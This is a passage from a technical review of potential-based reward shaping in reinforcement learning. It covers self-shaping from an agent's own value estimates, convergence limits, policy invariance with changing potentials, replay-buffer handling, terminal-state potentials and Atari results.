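An overestimate at s' therefore raises the target for the state before it and lowers the targets in s' itself. Suppose the small task has settled with η = 1 and γ = 0.9, and the estimate for B then becomes 0.1 too high. If the agent keeps going from A to B to the goal, the errors develop as follows:

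| After pass | Error at A, α = 0.5 | Error at B, α = 0.5 | Error at A, α = 1 | Error at B, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.18 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.36 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | −0.1 |

With α = 0.5, the deduction at B removes the overestimate in one visit, and the estimate at A recovers on the next pass. With α = 1, the deduction turns the overestimate into an equally large underestimate. The error at B keeps changing sign, and each change reaches A at a time when it makes the error there larger.

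If the agent must follow this path, an underestimate behaves the same way with the signs reversed. When the agent can choose, underestimates last longer, as they do with coarse values. Suppose B's estimate is 0.2 too low and the agent could instead go to another state that is just as good. The target for moving to B falls by 0.9 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.36, twice as much as it would without shaping. The agent therefore avoids B, and the error persists even though one visit would correct it at α = 0.5.

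The maximum in Q-learning also favours overestimates. If two actions are both worth 0.5 and their estimates are 0.4 and 0.6, V is 0.6, although the errors average zero. Shreyas reports, from both theory and experiments, that over-relaxed Q-learning overestimates values this way. Self-shaping does too, because it differs from over-relaxed Q-learning only in the scale of the values. But the bias isn't necessarily worse than in ordinary Q-learning. If V(s) and V(s') are both too high by the same amount, subtracting V(s) offsets part of the error. With γ = 0.99 and η = 2, the target is then too high by 0.97 times that amount, compared with 0.99 times without shaping. An error in V(s') alone is a bigger problem, because the target multiplies it by 2.97.

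As a remedy, Shreyas proposes keeping two tables. The method picks the best action from one table and takes that action's value from the other, for both V(s) and V(s'). An action overvalued by chance in one table is less likely to be overvalued in the other. This made the method less biased than the one-table version.

In *SLOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) worry more about underestimates. Their agent learns a model of its environment and uses self-shaping in tasks where success is rare. Frequent failures can pull all value estimates towards zero, leaving an almost flat potential that gives little guidance. They therefore train the value network to correct underestimates slightly more strongly than overestimates, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. A small imbalance worked better than equal weights, but a large one reduced performance, which they attribute to inflated values making the potential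 less reliable.

### Freezing the potential

Li and colleagues also prove a contraction for any positive η, apparently removing the limit on η. They take the potential from a target network and hold it fixed while the agent updates its other estimates. The shaping rewards are then the same for any two tables being compared, so they cancel, leaving only the usual contraction factor γ.

This proof covers one period with a fixed potential. To see what happens over many periods, suppose the agent learns the shaped values completely before it updates the potential. With V₀ for the optimal values of the unshaped task, the new estimates are

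V_new = V₀ − ηV_old

Each period multiplies the error by −η. With η = 1, the estimate for B in the small task would go from 0 to 1 and back repeatedly, never reaching its settled value of 0.5. With η = 2, the swings would double in size each period. In both cases the estimates would converge within each period, as the proof shows, but not from one period to the next.

Li and colleagues avoid such abrupt changes by updating the target network as a slow moving average. If each update moves the average a fraction β of the way towards the new values, it multiplies the error by 1 − β(1+η) instead. With β = 0.01, any η below 199 is stable in this calculation. In their experiments, η = 1 worked best, and larger values reduced performance.

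Freezing may also help explain why Adamczyk and colleagues got much better results when the potential came from the online network. In DQN, the target network already supplies V(s'). If it also supplies the potential, and the online network has time to fit its targets fully, each new copy amounts to one exact update of the whole table with α = 1. This case has the narrowest limit, and in the two-state cycle each copy multiplies the difference by −1.34.

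If the potential comes from the online network, the estimates and the potential settle together between copies. In the cycle, each new copy then multiplies the difference by −0.8/1.54, or about −0.52. For any fixed policy and any η of 0 or more, the errors shrink at each copy by a factor of at most

γ/(1 + η(1−γ))

This calculation assumes that values are stored in a table and that learning finishes between copies. On Atari, the 1,000 steps between copies were probably too few for learning to finish, so the difference in stability may have been smaller in practice.

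### Why the proofs don't cover neural networks

All of a neural network's estimates share the same weights, so correcting one state can increase the error in another, whereas changing one estimate in a table leaves the others alone. A contraction proof shows that the targets are closer to the right values than the current estimates are, but not that a training step moves the network closer to those values.

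Even a model with a single weight u can diverge. Suppose it estimates the value of one state as u and the value of the next as 2u. There are no rewards, so u = 0 would be exactly right. If the agent trains only on the step from the first state to the second, the self-shaped TD(0) update is

u ← u + α(1+η)(2γ − 1)u

Raising the estimate for the first state also raises its target, by almost twice as much when γ is close to 1. For any γ above 0.5, u grows without limit from any starting value other than zero. Shaping speeds up this divergence but doesn't cause it. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies u by about 1.10 without shaping and 1.29 with η = 2. A smaller α only slows the growth, so the step sizes calculated to be safe for a table don't prevent it.

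This model is linear, but in a nonlinear neural network the effect of one update on other states changes as the weights change, so the calculation with a fixed matrix P no longer describes how the errors develop. Bahrpeyma notes that the theory of changing potentials describes the shaped task, not the behaviour of a particular learning algorithm. With function approximation, bootstrapping and replayed experience, the network must fit moving targets, and the existing theorems don't establish whether it will succeed.

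## Does the policy-invariance guarantee hold when learning itself moves the potential?

The 1999 proof of policy invariance assumes a fixed potential. If the potential changes during training, the shaping rewards along a path still cancel, provided that the agent adds and later deducts the same number for each state it passes through, so the best policy for the task stays best under shaping. The agent may still not find that policy, because its estimates can mix rewards it received under different potentials. Some of the disagreement about the guarantee comes from treating the claim that the best policy stays the same and the claim that the agent will find it as one.

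### Does the potential have to settle first?

Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn their shaping rewards while they learn the task. Laud warned that if these rewards keep changing, they may not favour any one strategy for long. The agent then has no fixed shaped task to solve and may not find a good solution. Laud was more optimistic about rewards that come from a potential. The agent converges to an optimal policy if the potential converges, but it cannot converge if the potential grows without limit.

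In one of Laud's tests, the agent had to cross a grid of 100 by 100 cells from the lower left corner to the upper right. Its only built-in knowledge was that moving up or moving right was good, and it learned the potentials itself. After each good move from s to s', it adjusted Φ(s') to bring γΦ(s') − Φ(s) closer to 35. Learning converged after about 800,000 actions on average, or about 3.5 million if only one of the two directions counted as good. Both were faster than learning without shaping.

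The method works because an agent moving only up and right never returns to the same cell. If moves down also counted as good, the agent could alternate between two cells, and each move would raise the potential of the cell it entered, without limit. Laud therefore ruled out advice that rewards such cycles.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, attribute to Laud the view that the potential must converge before the agent can. In the thesis, Laud claims only that convergence of the potential is sufficient, and leaves open what happens when a potential keeps changing but stays bounded.

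### How a moving potential cancels

Devlin and Kudenko write the shaping reward with a time attached to each potential:

F = γΦ(s',t') − Φ(s,t)

Here the agent arrives in s at time t and in s' at time t'. The terms along a path cancel as in the 1999 proof, because the agent adds each state's potential on arrival and later subtracts that same value. Under the same conditions as before, only −Φ(s₀,0) remains, where s₀ is the path's state at time 0.

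The same argument works from any later state. The value of taking action a in state s at time t is therefore

Q*(s,a) − Φ(s,t)

The agent fixes Φ(s,t) before it chooses an action in s, so every action's value loses the same amount and the ranking of the actions stays the same. This holds whatever caused the potential to change between visits.

The self-shaped agent in the small task with states A and B is an example, with η = 1, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. On its first three passes from A through B to the goal, it received these rewards, with shaping included:

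| Pass | Reward from A to B | Reward from B to goal | Shaped return | Φ(A) at the start | Shaped return + Φ(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

The individual rewards changed as the agent learned, but the shaped return always equaled the original return, 0.9, minus the potential of A at the start of the pass.

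The time stamps matter. Suppose B's potential is 0.5 when the agent arrives, and an update lowers it to 0.4 before the agent leaves. Under Devlin and Kudenko's formula, the agent still deducts 0.5. If it deducted 0.4 instead, the return from A would be too high by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, as large as the true difference between moving to B and staying at A.

Storing the potentials in a table mostly avoids this problem. After moving from A to B, the agent updates only its estimate for A, so when it leaves B it deducts the same potential it used on arrival. The exception is an action that leaves the agent in the same state, because the update can then change that state's potential. With a neural network, any update can change the potential of every state, so the agent has to store the value it used on arrival and deduct that when it leaves.

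### A maze with random potentials

Devlin and Kudenko tested their result in a maze where the shortest route takes 41 steps. Each step gave a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gave 100. A Q-learning agent trained for 1,000 episodes with a learning rate of 0.05 and no discounting. It took random actions less and less often, and stopped taking them after 500 episodes. The researchers repeated the experiment 100 times.

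In one version, each state the agent entered got a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another, the random number lay between 0 and the state's distance from the goal, so states further away tended to have higher potentials. Neither potential converged. The agents still learned the 41-step route in both versions, though they took longer than an agent without shaping.

This refutes the view that the potential must converge first. However, the potentials in the maze only vary randomly around fixed averages. In the first version, the average potential of every state is 25, so the average shaping reward is 25 − 25 = 0. In the second, the average potential is half the distance to the goal, so the average shaping reward is −0.5 for a step toward the goal and +0.5 for a step away. The 1999 proof covers fixed potentials, and Q-learning can average out the noise.

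When an agent computes the potential from its own estimates, the potential changes with those estimates rather than varying at random around a fixed average. The agent's choice of actions also changes with the estimates, and the maze doesn't test this case.

Devlin and Kudenko also tried random potentials in a game for two learning agents. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 5, and a risky one, where the two agents receive 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate on the risky branch less than 10% of the time. With random potentials, they did so more often and never settled on the combination that loses 10.

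This fits the theory for multiple agents, in which potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies where no agent gains by changing only its own. Shaping can affect which equilibrium the agents reach, because it changes how they explore. In this game the change happened to help, although the potentials contained no useful information.

### What if the potential depends on the learner?

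Bahrpeyma accepts that the terms cancel but limits where the guarantee holds. If the potential depends only on time, adding time to the state makes the shaped task an ordinary MDP again. The same approach works if the potential depends on a simple summary of experience, such as visit counts. If it depends on the learner's value estimates, replay buffer or current policy, the state would have to include all of these. Bahrpeyma argues that a result about this enlarged process is not a result about the original task, where invariance "does not follow and should not be claimed".

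If invariance means that the same behaviour is best with and without shaping, the guarantee holds even when learning changes the potential. The enlarged state is (s,m), where s is the environment's state and m is everything in the learner's memory, including its value table. An action can change the memory and therefore every later potential, but those later potentials cancel in the shaped return. From (s,m), the shaped return is the original return minus Φₘ(s), the potential of s under memory m. The environment's transitions and task rewards don't depend on m, so the best actions in (s,m) are the ones that are best in s in the original task, whatever the memory contains.

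If the task never ends, this argument requires the potentials to stay bounded. A designer can ensure this, but potentials learned by an agent may grow without limit. In the earlier cycle of two states, with γ = 0.8 and η = 0.3, each simultaneous update multiplied the difference between the estimates by −1.34. If the agent makes one such update per step, discounting shrinks the last potential by a factor of 0.8 while learning enlarges it by a factor of 1.34, so the leftover term in the return grows by about 7% per step instead of vanishing. The agent has no choices in that cycle, but in a task with choices such a term could favour the wrong one, so Laud's warning about diverging potentials still holds.

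Bahrpeyma is right in a different sense, because the original states alone no longer define a single shaped task. The reward for a given move depends on when the agent makes it. The usual convergence theorem for Q-learning assumes a fixed table of values to find, and the shaped task has none until the potential settles.

### Estimates from different times

Devlin and Kudenko noticed that a changing potential can alter how an agent ranks its actions. If the potential of a state rises, the next update for an action leading there includes the increase, while the estimates for other actions stay the same. They argue that any resulting mistakes are temporary because the agent will converge under the standard conditions for Q-learning. But the standard proof assumes that rewards follow a fixed probability distribution, so a separate proof is needed for a potential that keeps changing.

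The trouble comes from bootstrapping. The cancellation needs the whole path, but Q-learning looks one step ahead and uses a stored estimate for the rest. Suppose the estimate for s' is exactly right for an older potential, so that it equals V*(s') − Φ_old(s'). The average target for taking action a in s is then

Q*(s,a) − Φ_now(s) + γ [ Φ_now(s') − Φ_old(s') ]

The last term is an error, and it can differ between actions because they lead to different states.

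For example, suppose a coarse model gives A a potential of 0.45 and B a potential of 0.5, and the agent has learned the correct shaped values for these potentials. New data then lower B's potential to 0.3. The target for moving from A to B drops from 0.45 to 0.27, while the target for staying at A remains 0.36. Staying now looks better, although the task hasn't changed. When the agent next goes from B to the goal, the shaping term subtracts only 0.3, so the agent's estimate for B rises towards 0.7. Once the estimate reaches 0.7, the target for moving to B returns to 0.45.

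If the potential stops changing, errors like this disappear as the agent revisits the affected states, and if it changes slowly, they stay small. If it changes about as fast as the agent learns, new errors can appear before the agent has corrected the old ones. Laud's condition isn't necessary, but it removes this source of error.

Even without bootstrapping, an agent can rank actions incorrectly. Take one state with two actions, a and b, which end the episode with rewards of 10 and 9. Suppose the state's potential is 2 whenever the agent tries a and 0 whenever it tries b. In every episode, the shaped return is the task reward minus the current potential, consistent with the theory. But the average shaped returns are 8 for a and 9 for b, so an agent that averages its returns will prefer the worse action, however much data it collects.

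This case is artificial, but a milder version occurred in the earlier run of self-shaping on the same two actions, where the worse action looked better for a while before the estimates recovered. In the maze, this kind of bias averages out because the random potentials don't depend on which action the agent is about to take.

Whether learning converges depends on the method. The usual tabular convergence results cover agents that fix the potential before shaping starts, and self-shaping has its own contraction proof for small η. If the agent learns coarse values or episode statistics alongside its policy, a proof has to cover both learning processes together, because each affects the other.

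The guarantee can fail, as it did for one published method. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed dynamic potential-based advice, in which an agent learns a potential for each state-action pair from an adviser's rewards. They claimed that starting this potential at zero would preserve the optimal policy. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-wrote, showed that the optimal policy can still change. Shaping lowers an action's value by its current potential, not its initial one, and the current potential differs between actions. On a two-by-two grid with bad advice, the agent failed to learn the optimal policy, even with more random exploration.

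The agent did learn it when the researchers added the current potential back to the estimates before each choice. But with this correction, the agent learned more slowly even with good advice than with none. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to older potentials still in the stored estimates. A potential over states alone doesn't need the correction, because at any one time it lowers the estimates for all actions in a state equally. The stored estimates can still be out of date in the same way.

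### Can an agent gain by changing later potentials?

An agent can't gain by changing the potential within one episode, because the changes cancel, but it can gain across episodes. Shaping lowers each episode's return by the potential of its starting state, which depends partly on what the agent learned in earlier episodes.

In the small task, the shaped return was 0.9 on the second pass and 0.45 on the third. The agent took the same route both times, but by the third pass it had learned that A was valuable, so it began with a larger deduction. An agent that kept its estimate for A at zero would collect twice as much shaped reward per episode from then on.

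Ordinary Q-learning won't find this trick, because no target includes rewards from after the end of an episode. But an outer program that tunes the agent's settings could find it. If the program chose η or the learning rate by summing shaped rewards over all of training, it might select settings that keep the agent from learning. Such a program should use the task's own rewards instead.

In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) avoid the problem by treating all of training as one long decision problem, called a Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP). Its state includes the agent's whole history h of states, actions and rewards. The potential φ(h) can depend on anything in that history and doesn't reset to zero between episodes. The shaping rewards over the agent's whole lifetime then add up to minus the potential before its first action.

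They prove that this form always preserves the best learning algorithm for a given range of tasks, and that no other form always does. They tested it with two slot machine arms that paid out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. An outer learner searched for a good strategy for playing 10 rounds without knowing which arm was which. They shaped its rewards using the number of times the strategy had pulled whichever arm paid out first. When they used this number directly as a bonus, the outer learner settled on strategies that stuck to that arm too persistently, even when it was the worse one. When they used the number as a potential, the outer learner improved faster than without shaping and still reached the optimal strategy.

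Since an agent's value estimates depend on its history, a potential based on them could fit this form. But in this theorem only the outer learner receives the shaping rewards, while the inner agent learns from the task's own rewards. So the theorem doesn't show that an agent will converge when it learns from rewards shaped by its own value estimates.

### Potentials that only rise

If the potential isn't reset between episodes, the terms within one episode no longer cancel completely. For an episode of N steps that starts at time t, what remains is

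γᴺφ(h_{t+N}) − φ(h_t)

The agent's behaviour can affect the potential at the end of an episode, so the best policy for the shaped rewards may differ from the best policy for the task. Lidayan and colleagues point out that Devlin and Kudenko's proof leaves out the episodic case.

If the potential φ is bounded and never falls during training, then for any tolerance ε there is a point in training after which any policy that is best for the shaped rewards provably comes within ε of the best possible return in the original task. Shaping can give a policy an unearned advantage only if the policy raises φ before the episode ends. Since φ is bounded and never falls, it cannot keep rising by ε or more, so this advantage eventually stays below ε.

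The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length, and it doesn't establish how long the wait will be. It also concerns the best policy for the shaped rewards, so it doesn't guarantee that a learner will find that policy.

In one example, the agent chooses among 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward from the environment. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. With γ = 0.9, after 20 levers, trying a new one gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 21 − 20 = −1.1, while pulling an old one gives −2, so the agent has a reason to explore. Once it has tried all 100, every pull gives −10, so shaping no longer affects its choice. In the experiment, a DQN agent tried more levers with this potential than without it and still learned to pull the right one every time. With a bonus for varied behaviour instead, the agent kept switching between the right lever and others.

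They also found a practical benefit in Mountain Car, where the car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed. A direct reward for distance from the bottom taught the agent to avoid the goal to keep collecting the reward. Using the current distance as an ordinary potential preserved the optimal policy but didn't help learning, possibly because the car was penalized every time it rolled back. The greatest distance so far, smoothed over time, worked better as a potential because it doesn't fall when the car rolls back. With it, the agent learned to reach the goal sooner than without shaping. Each result is an average of 10 runs.

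The condition requires that φ never fall from one step to the next, and most potentials learned from experience don't meet it. Even if each state's value only rises during training, φ can still fall when the agent moves to a lower-valued state. In the small task, the self-shaped estimates for A and B rose from zero to 0.45 and 0.5 without ever falling, but the potential still drops by 0.05 whenever the agent steps back from B to A. Coarse values and scores from past episodes have the same problem, because their usefulness depends on some states scoring lower than others.

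Other potentials that an agent could derive from its experience do qualify. In a task with finitely many states, these include the number of state groups it has entered and the number of different moves it has recorded in a graph. The highest return of any episode so far also qualifies if returns are bounded. These potentials reward discovery, but once there is nothing new to find, they don't indicate which of two familiar states is better. A measure of surprise, such as the error in the agent's predictions, doesn't qualify because it can rise and fall. An agent could raise it by watching a screen of random noise just before an episode ends.

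Lidayan and colleagues suggest combining a rising potential with an ordinary potential over states, which the agent may replace only between episodes. A self-shaped agent could follow this rule by copying its value estimates at the start of each episode and using the copy as the potential throughout. The potential would then be fixed within each episode, so the 1999 proof would apply. But the agent's estimates would carry over from one episode to the next, along with any errors from earlier potentials. With enough learning between copies, the estimates could still swing back and forth forever, as with the frozen potentials described earlier.

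## How should replayed transitions and episode endings be handled?

DQN and similar agents keep their transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. In the Atari experiments by Adamczyk and colleagues, the buffer held the latest 100,000 transitions, and the agent drew 32 of them for an update after every fourth step. It therefore used each transition about eight times and updated its value network 25,000 times before the transition left the buffer. If the potential comes from that network, a shaping reward computed when the transition was collected soon stops matching the current potential.

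### Three rules for a stored reward

Take the small task with states A and B and γ = 0.9. Suppose the agent stored its transitions when both potentials were zero, and the potentials have since risen to 0.45 for A and 0.5 for B. The agent can keep the shaping rewards as stored, recompute both terms with the current potential, or recompute only the term for the state it entered. Including the task reward, the totals are:

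| Move | As stored | Both terms recomputed | Only the arrival term recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.45 − 0.45 = 0 | 0.45 |
| Stay at A | 0 | 0.405 − 0.45 = −0.045 | 0.405 |
| B to goal | 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0.405 − 0.5 = −0.095 | 0.405 |

Under the first two rules, heading straight for the goal is still best. Under the third, the agent gains reward whenever it enters A or B and loses nothing when it leaves. Going from A straight to the goal is worth 0.45 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.35, but moving back and forth between A and B forever is worth about 4.29. The same fault made Randløv and Alstrøm's agent ride its bicycle in circles.

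Bahrpeyma identifies which proof, if any, covers each rule. Keeping the stored rewards fits Devlin and Kudenko's theorem for changing potentials, as long as each reward was computed using each state's potential from when the agent arrived there. Recomputing both potential terms gives ordinary shaping with the current potential, so the 1999 proof applies until the potential is next revised. No proof covers recomputing only one term.

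Both terms in the contraction proof for self-shaping also come from the same table, so the proof fits the second rule. Adamczyk and colleagues follow this rule in practice, because their agent redefines the rewards just before it calculates the learning targets.

Stored rewards have a drawback that the theorem doesn't address. The potentials cancel along the path the agent took, but a random sample mixes transitions from many versions of the potential. Suppose the estimates have settled at 0.45 for A and 0.5 for B. The agent has moved from A to B recently, but last stayed at A when the potentials were still zero. The target for moving is correctly 0.45. The target for staying should be 0.36, but the old reward of 0 makes it 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. This halves the action gap from 0.09 to 0.045, and the gap stays too small until the agent tries staying again.

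### What recomputing both terms does to the estimates

Recomputing both terms avoids this mixture, but each revision gives the agent a different fixed-potential problem. For an agent with a table, Wiewiora's equivalence shows what this involves. Let

W(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s)

While the potential stays fixed, W changes exactly as an unshaped agent's Q-table would. When the agent switches to a new potential and keeps its Q-values, every entry of W changes by Φ_new(s) − Φ_old(s). Revising the potential therefore has the same effect as adding the change in potential to an unshaped agent's estimates.

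This can help if the agent knows little about a state and the new potential is more accurate, but it can also undo learning. If W is already correct at 1 for the move from B to the goal, lowering B's potential by 0.2 reduces it to 0.8, and the agent has to learn the difference again. The usual convergence results apply once the revisions stop, with W at that point as the starting table, so they don't apply if the revisions continue forever.

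Bahrpeyma suggests revising the potential only at set intervals and emptying or reweighting the buffer each time, or limiting how quickly the potential can change. Emptying the buffer would have discarded up to 100,000 of the Atari agent's transitions per revision. Agents that add up several rewards in one learning target need extra care, because the potentials between those steps cancel only if all the rewards follow the same rule. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that compares these options. Agents such as PPO, which learn only from fresh data, avoid the storage problem, but their rewards still change as the potential does.

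In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, the agent shows pairs of images to a vision-language model, asks which is closer to the goal, and trains a potential on the answers. After each round of training, it recomputes the shaping rewards in its buffer.

The paper relies on the theorem for changing potentials. Bahrpeyma objects that the paper doesn't make clear whether the agent recomputes one term of the shaping reward or both, and that the theorem covers neither case. The most natural reading is that the agent recomputes both, in which case the 1999 proof covers each version of the potential separately.

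### When the potential changes between arrival and departure

The choice of version also matters for new transitions. The simplest code calculates both terms with the potential that is current when the agent leaves a state. If Φₜ is the version at step t, the shaping reward for the move from sₜ to sₜ₊₁ is

γΦₜ(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(sₜ)

At the next step, the agent deducts Φₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁), which may differ from the Φₜ(sₜ₊₁) that it received on arrival. To find the effect on the return, multiply each reward by γᵗ and collect the terms for each state. For every t from 1 onwards, the state sₜ adds γᵗΦₜ₋₁(sₜ) when the agent arrives and subtracts γᵗΦₜ(sₜ) when it leaves. The starting state has only a departure term. If the final term vanishes as usual, the shaping rewards add up to

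−Φ₀(s₀) + Σ γᵗ [ Φₜ₋₁(sₜ) − Φₜ(sₜ) ]

The sum on the right contains every revision made while the agent is in the affected state. This sum is zero under Devlin and Kudenko's rule.

Suppose an update at step 1 raises the potential of the agent's current state from 2 to 5. With γ = 0.9, the agent received 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for entering the state and loses 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for leaving it. The return changes by 0.9 × (2 − 5) = −2.7. A route that avoids this state has no such loss, so the agent may turn away from a state just after learning that it is better than expected. A downward revision makes a disappointing state look attractive.

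If no single revision changes a potential by more than δ, the error is at most δγ/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 this is 99δ, so revisions of 0.001 per step can add up to an error of about 0.1. The error disappears as the revisions stop. Storing the arrival potential, as described earlier, avoids it. Recomputing both terms for the whole buffer also removes it from the stored rewards, because they then all use the same version of the potential.

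### Online network or target network?

Bahrpeyma suggests computing a value-based potential from the target network and updating it less often than the value estimates. This should keep the learning targets steadier, but Bahrpeyma offers it only as a design suggestion. In the comparison by Adamczyk and colleagues mentioned earlier, however, self-shaping improved performance only with the rapidly changing online network.

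Two effects described earlier may partly explain this. The online network adds newer information about the next state to the learning target, and a potential that stays frozen between copies can narrow the range of stable η.

The calculation with W suggests another reason. In a table, a potential that stays fixed between copies affects W only in a single jump at each new copy. On Atari, the agent had only 250 updates to adjust to one jump before the next. An online potential spreads the change over those updates.

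A potential can also change slowly without jumping, like the moving average that worked well for Li and colleagues. The result from Adamczyk and colleagues is therefore weak evidence against slow potentials in general. Slow updates also seem safer when the potential comes from a coarse model or past episodes, because a delay then only makes the guidance older and doesn't affect the agent's estimate of the next state's value.

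### Why the final potential must be zero

If an episode ends in state s_N after N steps, shaping leaves the term γᴺΦ(s_N) in the episode's return, as the 1999 proof showed. The agent can influence this term, so Grześ requires Φ(s_N) = 0.

Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 5 and failing gives 0. The designer sets the goal's potential to zero but overlooks the failure state, for which a learned network outputs a potential of 10. With γ = 0.99, an agent that fails after 20 steps collects an extra 0.99²⁰ × 10, or about 8.2. This is more than it can earn at the goal, so the best policy for the shaped rewards is to fail as quickly as possible.

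In an earlier attempt to solve this problem, Grześ set the shaping reward of the last move to zero, rather than setting the potential of the last state to zero. This doesn't work because the potential of the state before the end is never subtracted. The term γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_{N−1}) remains in the return, and the agent can increase it by finishing the episode from a state with a high potential.

Giving every final state the same nonzero potential is safe only without discounting. With γ = 0.9 and a final potential of 10, an episode that ends after 5 steps gets a bonus of 5.9, while one that ends after 20 steps gets only 1.2, so the agent has a reason to end episodes early.

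Grześ also shows the problem in a two-agent game. The agents lose 10 if they reach one particular final state, which the first agent would normally avoid by taking another branch. A large enough potential on that state creates a new Nash equilibrium in which both agents go there.

A learned value network doesn't by itself give a potential of zero at the end of an episode. When an episode ends, DQN uses only the last reward as its target, without the network's estimate for the final state. Since the agent takes no actions in that state, training never corrects the estimate. It will usually be close to the estimates for similar states, such as the image just before a crash. Code that uses the network as a potential must therefore set Φ(s') to zero when an episode ends, as well as dropping V(s') from the target.

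Setting the final state's potential to zero is easy to overlook in self-shaping, which needs only one changed line of code. Suppose η = 1, γ = 0.99, and the agent is in a state whose true value is 1, so its settled estimate is 0.5. An action that ends the episode with no reward should have a target of −0.5, which is 1 below the best action. If the network also outputs 0.5 for the final state and the code doesn't set its potential to zero, the target is 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005, only about 0.5 below the best action. This error could matter in Atari training, where Adamczyk and colleagues treated the loss of a life as the end of an episode.

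When the final potential is correctly set to zero, shaping subtracts the full potential of the state the agent leaves on its last move. If that potential is larger than the goal reward, the agent gets a negative immediate reward when it first reaches the goal, although the best policy stays the same. The potential trained on a vision-language model's answers avoids this by staying below 0.9 in tasks with a goal reward of 1.

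### Unknown states in R-max

The leftover term can also be useful. R-max, the model-based algorithm described earlier, plans only as far as the first state it hasn't modeled well, so that state's potential is left over as a bonus.

Grześ uses this to correct Asmuth and colleagues' argument that the potential must never be too low. In his version, the planner adds the potential to the optimistic value that R-max assumes for unknown states. A low potential can then delay a visit to an unknown state but can't prevent it. The potential must be nonnegative in unknown states and zero in known final states, but it can take any value elsewhere.

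### Time limits are not always endings

Many training runs stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. Grześ applies the zero rule to these cases too. A state's potential is zero if the episode stops there, but the state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue. This is correct if rewards after the limit don't count, as in a game with a fixed number of moves.

Sometimes the limit exists only to restart the agent from a new position, and the task itself would continue. The agent's last target should then still include V(s'), and it must also include Φ(s'). The shaped estimate V(s') is already lower by Φ(s'), so leaving out the potential would subtract it without adding it back.

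Suppose a limit stops the agent at A, which has an unshaped value of 0.9, a potential of 0.45 and therefore a shaped value of 0.45. With γ = 0.9, A adds the following to the last target:

| | V(A) included | V(A) left out |
|---|---|---|
| Φ(A) included | 0.9 × (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.81, correct if the task continues | 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405, a bonus for stopping at A |
| Φ(A) left out | 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405, too low if the task continues | 0, correct for a true ending |

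The code should therefore include both or leave out both. This requires separate signals for true endings and time limits, because a single "episode over" signal doesn't distinguish them.

In the robot tasks used with the vision-language model, episodes end only at a time limit of 500 or 280 steps, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step in which the object is in its goal position. If the agent includes V(s') at the limit but sets the potential to zero, it loses up to 0.9 on the last transition of each episode. Its observations don't include the time, so this loss is averaged over all similar states. The average loss is only about 0.002 per step if the agent spends 400 steps at the goal, but it could be nearly 0.1 per step in a ten-step episode.

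## Does shaping from its own estimates make an agent learn faster?

Self-shaping raised the typical score on Atari games in its largest deep-learning test so far. The gain is probably real, but the way the researchers chose the shape-scale η exaggerates it in individual games, and the experiments don't isolate its cause.

### Forty Atari games

Adamczyk and colleagues trained DQN agents on 40 games with γ = 0.99 and seven values of η: 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, with five runs for every combination of game and η. For each game, they picked the non-zero η with the highest mean score and compared it with the unshaped agent. Self-shaping raised the score by more than 10% in 21 games, more than doubling it in 5 of them, and lowered it in 6.

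The median score over all 40 games rose from 45% without shaping to 60% with the best η, about 2, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. The shaped agents were already ahead after about 1.5 million steps, and several values of η kept an advantage until the end. Negative values of η did worse than even η = 10.

At this discount factor, an η of 2 is about 400 times the limit in the convergence proof, so the proof cannot explain why training worked.

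### How much of the gain is luck?

The game-by-game comparison gives self-shaping six chances to beat a single baseline. Suppose η made no difference and scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 20%. The average of five runs would then have a standard error of about 9%, and the best of six such averages would exceed the true mean by about 11% on average. An apparent gain of 10% would therefore not be unusual.

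Self-shaping also did worse in about as many games as would be expected by chance. If all seven settings were equally good, the unshaped agent would come first in one game out of seven, or about 5.7 games out of 40. It came first in 6. The low number of losses is therefore no evidence of a benefit, although some settings may have helped while others hurt. The five doubled scores are harder to attribute to luck, unless the unshaped agent scored close to zero in those games, in which case a small gain would be enough to double its score.

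*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines this kind of selection with DQN on small control tasks. The error from choosing the best-looking setting grows with the number of settings and shrinks with the number of runs. With ten runs or fewer, choosing a separate setting for each task gave an error several times larger than choosing one setting for all tasks.

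The median score is better evidence because it uses one η for all games and draws on 200 runs per setting. But with 40 games, the median is the average of the two middle scores, so a few games near the middle can change it a lot. Several values of η gave a lasting gain, which makes a pure accident less likely.

Choosing η on one set of runs and testing it on another would remove the selection problem. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (2024) does this for learning rates on simple control tasks, using 30 runs to choose the rate and 100 new ones to measure performance. That many runs on Atari would take a very large amount of computing time. The original experiment took about 1,600 days on a single graphics processor, and five new runs per game with η = 0 and η = 2 would take about 460 days.

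### What caused the gain?

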